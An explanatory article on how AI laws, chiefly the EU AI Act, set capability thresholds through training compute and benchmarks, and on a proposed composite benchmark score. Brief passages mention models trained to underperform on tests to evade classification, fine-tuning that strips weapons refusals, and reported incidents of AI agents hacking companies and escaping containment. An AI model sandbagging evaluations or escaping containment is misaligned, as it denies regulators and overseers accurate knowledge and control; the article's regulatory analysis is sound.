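# AI laws that set capability thresholds before the tests exist

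## What a legal threshold needs in order to work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a legal duty or classification applies to an AI model. The reasoning is that regulators should sort models by what they can do, because a model that can help someone build a weapon needs more oversight than a spelling checker. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main example. American executive orders and state laws do similar things by other means. Officials and legislators wrote these rules before there was an agreed way to measure the abilities they cover.

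A company that sells a large general-purpose model in Europe has extra duties if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51, in the European Commission's text as consolidated in July 2026, refers to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" but doesn't name any. The only number it gives is for the amount of computation used in training, which is not a measure of what the model can do.

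The gap extends beyond Europe. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compared European and American rules and found that regulators treat evaluation as essential but do not specify how to do it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no major framework defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how anyone could verify compliance.

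### The four parts of a threshold

A working threshold has a quantity, a cut-off, a procedure for measuring the quantity, and a legal consequence for anyone on the wrong side of the cut-off. British drink-driving law has all four.

In drink-driving law, the quantity is the proportion of alcohol in the driver's breath, blood or urine. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* sets the cut-off at 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, with equivalent figures for blood and urine. The procedure takes up far more text than the quantity or the cut-off. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, police first use a roadside device that a minister has approved, which indicates only whether the driver is likely to be over the limit. A second test, normally at a police station, supplies the evidence. The police must use the lower of two breath specimens, and prosecutors do not bring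 this charge below 40 micrograms. The consequence is that a driver over the limit commits an offence.

Without the middle two parts, the law would only prohibit driving with too much alcohol in the body. Drivers could not tell how many drinks they were allowed, police officers would not know which device to carry, and two courts could reach opposite verdicts on the same evening's drinking. Britain had a similar law before 1967, when the prosecution had to prove that drink had made the driver "unfit to drive". *Drinking and driving (1)* (Oldridge, 1970), a legal column for the haulage trade, describes how a police doctor put the suspect through several tests and certified an opinion. The suspect could call a second doctor, and the two often disagreed. The Road Safety Act 1967 replaced these conflicting opinions with a limit of 80 milligrammes of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, as measured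 by a laboratory test.

Once the parts are separate, a government can change one without changing the others. In December 2014, Scottish ministers lowered the breath limit to 22 micrograms through the *Road Traffic Act 1988 (Prescribed Limit) (Scotland) Regulations 2014*, but kept the same machines and the same offence.

The AI Act attaches legal consequences to classifying a model as high-impact, but only loosely defines the quantity to be measured. The cut-off is the capability level of the most advanced models, so it rises whenever a laboratory releases a better one. The Act doesn't specify a procedure for measuring whether a model reaches that level.

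### What goes into an AI score

The obvious procedure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. GPQA-Diamond, a well-known benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four answers each. Even a test like this leaves many choices to the person running it. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests independently, compared four popular software packages for GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompts and three different default settings for the randomness of the model's answers.

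Harder benchmarks require the model to act, such as by fixing a bug in real software. The tester then also has to supply a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. All these choices about how to get a model to perform are called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI tests, lists the model's reasoning mode, thinking effort, tools, scaffold and prompting strategy among these choices.

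A model's test score can depend heavily on how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it is allowed to use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute gave six leading models far larger token budgets than testers usually allow. Raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each attempt was right and 8.3 when they were not. The average gain was similar on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, though the test used only 12 problems and results differed widely between models. But on a medical benchmark and a software benchmark, the extra budget added only about 0.3 points. So a regulator could not simply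 add a standard correction to every low-budget score.

The scaffold also affects a model's score. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks. The largest gap for a single model was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks. That figure deserves some caution because it excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. One scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two. Still, Epoch AI reports swings of up to 11 and 15 points for two other models on a coding benchmark, so double-digit effects do not appear to be limited to one study.

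A legal threshold also needs to specify a scoring rule. El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time. If at least one success in three tries counts as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If all three tries must succeed, the chance is 0.7³, or about 34%.

A statute that set the threshold at 60% on a named benchmark would not be enough to determine which models it covers, because the same model could score above or below 60% depending on who tested it and how. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would have good reason to test with a small budget and a simple scaffold, whereas a driver cannot lower a breath-alcohol reading by making less effort. The measure therefore has to include the test, the procedure for running it and the scoring rule.

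### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. When Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond under different prompts and randomness settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. This is unsurprising with only 198 questions. If they are treated as a sample from a larger pool, a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about three points. A legal cut-off at 77% would therefore classify that model largely by chance. More questions, repeated runs and a margin like the one between 35 and 40 micrograms would all help.

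Validity is harder to achieve. A measure is valid if it tracks what it is supposed to track. El Filali and Bedar recount that OpenAI left a benchmark called BIG-bench out of its reported results for GPT-4 because the model had memorised a marker string meant to keep the test out of training data. GPT-4's score on BIG-bench might have been perfectly repeatable, but it would have reflected memory as much as skill.

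A legal threshold also needs a valid test, meaning one that measures the skill that worried the legislators. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) argues that benchmarks are fundamentally mismatched with what the EU's rules require. The concerns of those rules include offensive hacking ability and a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully, and a good score on science questions is weak evidence about either.

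Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* compares them to instruments with a limited range. If every task is too easy for two models, the scores cannot distinguish between them. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system approved using a saturated test may have quite different abilities and risks from those its score implies. This is a particular problem for the AI Act, which sets its threshold at the most advanced models, because those are the models that tests first fail to tell apart.

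### Why legislators reach for proxies

A proxy is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. Blood alcohol is a good proxy for dangerous driving, which is what Parliament wanted to prevent. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *A brief history of drink-driving policy* cites findings that drivers with 20 to 50 milligrammes per 100 millilitres of blood have at least three times the usual risk of dying in a crash, and those with 50 to 80 at least six times. But the proxy misses some cases, and Britain has kept the older offence of driving while unfit, which sets no numerical threshold, alongside the limit.

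The usual proxy for AI models is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips running continuously would take a little under twelve days.

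Compute thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and no choice of prompt or scaffold changes the figure afterwards. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such a threshold rests on three assumptions, all of which it considers problematic: that someone can measure or report the figure reliably, that the figure separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. The paper also notes that regulators depend on the developers' own figures.

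A compute limit needs regular revision to keep covering the same abilities, because developers need less compute each year to reach them. Epoch AI estimates that matching a given capability takes about a sixth of the training compute it took a year earlier. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two. An alcohol limit set in 1967 can still work because human bodies respond to alcohol much as they did then. Recital 111 of the AI Act provides for revision by describing an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks and indicators.

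### Leaving the measure to others

Legislators who cannot specify a measure, or who expect it to become outdated quickly, usually have someone else write it. The legal ways to delegate this differ in who writes the measure and how binding it is.

The EU's strongest tool for changing the details of a law after it passes is the delegated act, a binding rule that the Commission makes under powers granted by that law. It can supplement or amend only the law's non-essential parts, and either the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments can block it by objecting. Article 51 of the AI Act relies on delegated acts for both the compute figure and the missing benchmarks. The American counterpart is an agency rule. A department or agency, acting under a statute, writes the detail and usually publishes a draft for comment before issuing a binding text. British ministers make regulations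 in much the same way, and the regulations setting the Scottish alcohol limit needed a vote of the Scottish Parliament before they took effect.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Companies do not have to follow them, but a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. When standards for high-risk AI systems ran late, leaving companies without this presumption, the Commission proposed tying the start of the rules for those systems to the availability of standards or similar support.

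Guidelines and codes of practice have less legal force. Guidelines explain how an authority interprets the law and intends to apply it, but a court may interpret it differently. The Commission issued guidelines for general-purpose models in July 2025 (reproduced by the trade news site PPC Land, 2025). A code of practice is a voluntary document that companies, experts and officials write together. A company that signs it can cite it as evidence of compliance.

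None of these legal devices creates a measuring instrument. Scottish ministers could change the alcohol limit with a short regulation because the breath machines already existed. Where no instrument exists, whoever receives the delegated legal power must also solve the scientific problem, and sometimes that is the regulated company. El Filali and Bedar read Article 55 of the AI Act this way. It obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, while experts still dispute what those are.

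### Four questions for any such law

To judge how such a law has worked, we need to know what it left undefined, who was supposed to define it, what rule applied in the meantime, and what happened. The law may have left out the cut-off, the test procedure, or both. In the meantime, a proxy, an older law, or no rule at all may have applied.

Britain's drug-driving offence shows how the answers work together. Parliament made it an offence to drive with more than a "specified limit" of a controlled drug in the blood or urine, and left ministers to list the drugs and set the limits by regulation. Ministers took their figures from a panel of experts. Until the regulations came in 2014 and 2015, prosecutors could use the older offence of driving while unfit. The regulations set limits only for blood, as the Crown Prosecution Service explains. The police therefore have to take blood, even though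 the statute also mentions urine.

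## The EU AI Act's class of models with systemic risk

The AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Every provider (a company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists these duties alongside the heavier ones for providers whose models carry "systemic risk". The two tiers are separated by a capability threshold, which is based on two definitions in Article 3.

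Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to those capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model. Harm alone is not enough to meet this definition. If a middling model helped thousands of people commit fraud, the risk would not be systemic, because it would not be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

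### Three routes into the class

Under Article 51, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. In practice, training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is a third route, although legally it only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, which the provider may rebut with evidence. Because the Act names no benchmarks, classification depends mostly on this presumption.

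The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
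- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations
- its reach in the EU market
- its number of registered end-users

The list gives a number only for reach, which the Annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria, so two officials could apply them to the same model and disagree. But this looseness also lets the Commission act on a model that any single measure would miss.

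The Commission can also fill the gap in the capability route. Under Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. But this duty applies only "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, and it has no deadline. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that there is also no formula for adjusting the numerical threshold automatically. The power to supplement benchmarks is a little odd too, because it presupposes that some already exist.

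### Notification, rebuttal and penalties

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can know this before training starts, because companies allocate chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run and to notify it if the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also proposed that companies notify when they commit resources to that run. They wanted more clarity on how certain a company must be that it will exceed the threshold.

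Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but it can come before there is a model to test. A provider that wants to rebut the presumption must submit its arguments with the notification, so the guidelines accept forecasts of benchmark results, such as extrapolations from smaller models, as well as actual scores. They strongly advise providers to add details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is likely to use.

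The burden of proof is on the provider, whose evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark scores and anything else that affects capability. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because it regards them as part of how the provider manages systemic risks that the model still poses. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

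Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts is part of one lifecycle, so these duties begin before release and continue after it. Providers of open-source models lose their exemption from some of the ordinary paperwork once a model is classed as having systemic risk.

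To enforce these rules, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, require changes or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Failing to notify can itself lead to a fine.

### A line that moves with each release

The guidelines confirm that the European Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that can change. Its earlier Q&A also tied systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

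No fixed score can express a standard that depends on what "the most advanced" models can do. A threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test described earlier, might have picked out the leading models in one year, but a few years later it would pick out most new models, including cheap ones. A formula tied to the leaders' current scores could keep up, and researchers have proposed one. Using it would still require deciding matters that Article 3(64) leaves open, such as how many models count as "the most advanced" and how close another model must come to match them. It is also unclear what happens when one model leads in programming and another in biology.

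The rules produce their oddest result when competitors overtake a model. A model that led the field in January but that six others had passed by December would no longer have high-impact capabilities under the wording of the definition. But its training compute would be unchanged, so the presumption would still apply. Its provider could have argued against classification only when it notified the Commission, and under the guidelines, the test is whether the model was among the most advanced at that time. Article 52 lets providers request a reassessment only if the Commission designated their model under Annex XIII, and they must wait six months and give new reasons. A provider whose model was classified through the compute presumption has no express way to have the classification removed, unless the Commission raises the compute threshold. The Commission might agree to remove it anyway, but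 nothing in Article 52 obliges it to.

It's not obvious that a model should leave the class once newer models overtake it. If it could help someone break into a hospital's network in January, it can still do so in December. A relative definition makes sense if the worry is about unfamiliar abilities, which will probably appear first in the leading models, but a worry about a specific dangerous ability calls for a fixed threshold.

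### Estimating the compute

For many language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

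For example, Meta disclosed both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, within weeks of the Act's publication. The model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, but overestimates the compute of models that use only some of them at a time. *Training Compute Thresholds* discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One unnamed model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Assuming the chips ran at half that speed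 on average, the Commission gets about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Providers may use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it can leave unclear whether a model is above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be using up to 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the permitted error. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ could likewise correspond to a true figure above the threshold.

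Deciding which computation counts is harder. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that this likely covers fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training examples written by another model. If a company generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It need not count the compute for safety testing, failed experiments or training the "parent" models used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one.

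The exclusion for distillation matters because a model can use little compute to learn, by imitation, abilities that took a lot of compute to develop. The compute that a model uses to answer questions after release doesn't count as training compute either, although McFadyen and colleagues found that using more of it can raise scores considerably.

### How the rules treat three hypothetical providers

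Suppose a company plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notifies the Commission before it starts. The data turn out to be poor, and the finished model is far less capable than the leading models, but it is still classified as having systemic risk. The company had no reason to contest the presumption when it notified the Commission, because it expected a good model, and Article 52 does not provide for arguments that arise later. If it had waited for test results, it would have missed the notification deadline.

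A more pessimistic company could have sent forecasts of weak results with its notification. It would have chosen which benchmarks to forecast, and the Commission would have had to decide how far behind the leaders a model must be to avoid the systemic-risk classification. Neither the Act nor the guidelines give a figure.

Suppose a company uses distillation to build a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, and the model matches the leading models on most tests. On a literal reading of Articles 51 and 52, the model is in the upper tier as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission. But a footnote in the Commission's guidelines says that, until there is a delegated act, providers must notify only if a model crosses the compute threshold or if they modify an upper-tier model heavily enough. On the Commission's reading, then,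 this company does not have to notify it.

If the Commission noticed the model, it could designate it, and the extra duties would start when the Commission informed the company. Until then, the company has some legal risk, because the EU's Court of Justice might prefer the literal reading. The company can't easily protect itself by testing the model, since there is no official test.

The last case is a company that modifies someone else's model. Modifying a model can produce a new one under the Act, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes a provider. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, the modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model is in the upper tier, the modified one is too.

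If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, it must instead use a third of the legal threshold (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for its customers. In the Llama example, the limit would fall to about a quarter of its value with disclosure.

Most modifications are far below both limits, and the Commission acknowledges that few may meet the criterion at present. Yet a short fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals to help with weapons could greatly change its risks. The guidelines could cover such a case, because the one-third rule is only "indicative" and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that relied on the one-third rule would have little warning that the Commission might apply the broader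 test.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

Governments and experts began asking for a new threshold before the Commission could enforce the existing one. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its broader simplification of EU digital law. By April 2026, it still hadn't committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

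In the Joint Research Centre's study for the Commission, Erben and colleagues proposed reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that they also recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. The study carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

Much of the pressure comes from the number of models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, including two above 10²⁶. Its central forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. There is no equally firm count for 2026, though Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. These totals don't directly give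 the number of models the Act covers.

Even the estimates for past years involve some guesswork, because many developers don't publish their compute. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP from lesser-known laboratories, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of weaker models known to exceed that threshold. This is the reverse of the Act's method, which uses compute to identify models with high capability.

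Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the central forecast for 2028 by about half, to 81 models. That is still far more than "the most advanced models" would ordinarily suggest. A single increase would therefore help only temporarily, and the Commission would have to raise the threshold again.

Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, so by spring 2026 it was roughly two and a half years old, which is enough time for five doublings. If it had risen at the same rate as the leading models' compute, it would have grown by a factor of 32, to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

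To stay at the same level of ability, the threshold would have had to fall instead. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. Over two and a half years that is a factor of about 88, which would lower the threshold from 10²⁵ to roughly 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines already use 10²³ FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, so the systemic-risk class would include nearly every general-purpose model on the market.

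The definition in Article 3(64) is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. But the first reason for revision in Article 51(3) is "algorithmic improvements", which allow smaller training runs to produce stronger models and, taken alone, are a reason to lower it. France and Germany's argument for raising the threshold is good if the upper tier is meant for the few leading models, but poor if it is meant for every model that could do what worried legislators in 2023.

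The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3) to change the threshold or add benchmarks. It also does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, but no such list seems to be public, so outsiders can't check how the Commission has applied the threshold.

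### Enforcement so far

The upper tier's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowing.

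The best-known inquiry under the Act followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act applied to them. The Commission has since asked both companies about every case in which a model escaped containment, whether the EU was affected and what they changed afterwards. This is a serious use of the Act, but it doesn't test the threshold, because the companies' leading models would be in the upper tier on almost any reading of Article 3(64).

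The scientific panel helped to write those questions. The Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, so for the first ten months in which the upper tier's duties applied, nobody could issue a qualified alert about a model that the compute threshold had missed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the panel was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That work might eventually support a capability test, but the panel has not announced one.

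For now, the Commission relies heavily on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from three civil society organisations, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, which pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, and proposes a public taxonomy that would expose the choices behind their safety claims. The Commission also needs its own tests, because verified compute figures would show whether a company had crossed 10²⁵ FLOP but not whether its model matched the most advanced ones.

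Technical standards might have provided a common procedure for those tests, but work on them has not begun. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice. The code leaves much of the detail of risk tiers to the companies, and following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

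## Attempts to build the EU's missing capability test

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities. Its formula combines a model's scores on several existing benchmarks into one number and compares it with the number for a chosen reference model. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published the study in October 2025 in a collection of six by outside experts. The Joint Research Centre (2025) expects the collection to inform work on the AI Act, but the studies do not bind the Commission or state its position. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

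### One score from four tests

A regulator who runs a model on four benchmarks has to combine the four scores. The study does this with principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising a table with many columns. If a tailor measures the height, arm length and leg length of a hundred customers, a single number for overall size would capture most of the differences between them, because tall people tend to have long arms and legs. Principal component analysis finds that number by calculating the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most between customers.

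The researchers ran 33 models on four tests: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-Diamond (science), the hardest level of the MATH problem set, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, then calculated the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum explains 69% of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. The other 31% includes differences that a single number can't show, such as a model being much better at mathematics than its science scores suggest.

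Converted back to ordinary test scores, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-Diamond, L on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval. Each is a fraction, so 75% becomes 0.75. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of about zero. GPQA-Diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' scores on it were closer together, so each percentage point counts for more. After rescaling to account for this, the four tests count almost equally. The researchers also offer a simpler version that is close to a plain average.

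The cut-off is the score of whichever model the regulator considers borderline. The study uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scores 0.99. Two invented models show how the arithmetic works:

| Test | Weight | Model A: score | Model A: points | Model B: score | Model B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.75 | 1.950 | 0.65 | 1.690 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.635 | 0.40 | 1.308 |
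| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 1.265 | 0.45 | 1.035 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.782 | 0.85 | 1.683 |
| Total minus 5.25 | | | 1.38 | | 0.47 |

Model A is above the line and would have high-impact capabilities. Model B is below it and would not.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the exact weights. Nine of the 33 models reach the line with GPT-4o as the reference, but only two would with o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that scores 2.79. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the choice to the enforcement authority, which would therefore decide how close to the leading models a model must be.

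A few questions can also change the result. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below the line, and about three more correct answers out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond would have put it level with GPT-4o. The researchers checked the ranking by dropping one benchmark at a time and found little change. Their statistics imply that 18 to 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places, depending on which benchmark they dropped. This supports the ranking as a whole, but a legal threshold depends on the few models near the line, which are the most likely to swap.

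Some of the data also look wrong. The table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The researchers describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures, and estimated a few missing scores statistically. A regulator would have to clean the table before using it, because the weights come from it, so an error in one model's scores can affect every other model's.

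### How a provider would take the test

For real use, the study proposes adding two benchmarks that require a model to act: SWE-bench Verified, in which it fixes bugs in real software, and MLE-bench, in which it does machine-learning engineering. The study suggests using 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Under its criteria, a benchmark should be widely accepted, with more than 100 academic citations as one sign of that, and should either measure general ability or add a skill that the other tests miss. It should also be public, unsaturated and affordable, meaning roughly $1,000 and three days of a skilled person's time.

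Most models would not have to take every test. A provider would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if its model scored below 65%. Otherwise, it would move on to GPQA-Diamond and MATH level 5, with floors of 40% and 45%. Only a model that cleared all three floors would take the remaining tests and get an overall score. Model B, an invented example, just clears every floor but still falls short of the line. The percentages are only illustrative, but for the models in the study's table, they would have reduced testing without excluding any of the nine that reach the GPT-4o line. Eleven models in the table clear all three floors.

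Llama 3.1 405B would be exempt at the second step because it scored only 36% on GPQA-Diamond, even though its training compute was nearly four times the AI Act's threshold. The formula and the compute threshold therefore give different results for this model. Which result is right depends on which models count as "the most advanced", and the formula assumes an answer to that question.

The study fixes some of the testing conditions that can change a score. On the question-and-answer tests, the model writes out its reasoning, sees no worked examples and runs at a set level of randomness. On the software tasks, it gets three basic tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues do not require the best possible scaffold, because the test only has to rank models.

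However, the protocol doesn't set a token budget, and the study's data show why it should. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly ran out of tokens before it could answer and scored −2.66, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company, scored 1.83. R1 scored 50% on MMLU-Pro, which would have unintentionally exempted it at the first step.

A company that did want to cheat could train its model to fail the tests or run them half-heartedly. The study's answers are:

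- a ban on training with the test questions, which regulators would enforce through statistical analysis and whistleblowers
- the damage to a company's reputation from publishing poor scores
- a rule that the regulator's result prevails if it gets a much better score with the same method.

The argument from reputation is the weakest of these. A company could advertise scores that it got with a large token budget and an elaborate scaffold, then submit lower ones from the official procedure, without falsifying either set. Having the regulator repeat the test is a better safeguard, but the regulator would need access to the model and enough staff.

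The researchers recommend revising the benchmarks, the cut-off and the testing instructions every six months. The cut-off would move to separate the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. A model that competitors had overtaken could then leave the class, which the current rules do not expressly allow. But each revision would change the meaning of the score, because adding stronger models raises the averages and lowers an older model's score even if that model hasn't changed. Older models would also need to be retested on any new benchmarks. If every revision needed a delegated act, a six-month cycle would be hard to maintain.

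### What happens near the maximum

A model with perfect results on all four tests would score 10.15 − 5.25 = 4.90, so the formula can't measure ability beyond that. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 3.11 by early 2025, with 95% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval. About nine-tenths of the points it could still gain were in MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o3-mini and should easily clear the GPT-4o line, but the formula probably could not still rank them. A model with 97% on every test would score 4.60, and one with 99% would score 4.80. On GPQA-Diamond, the first would get six questions wrong and the second would get two wrong. One might be much better at working alone for a day on a hard problem, but these four tests would not show it.

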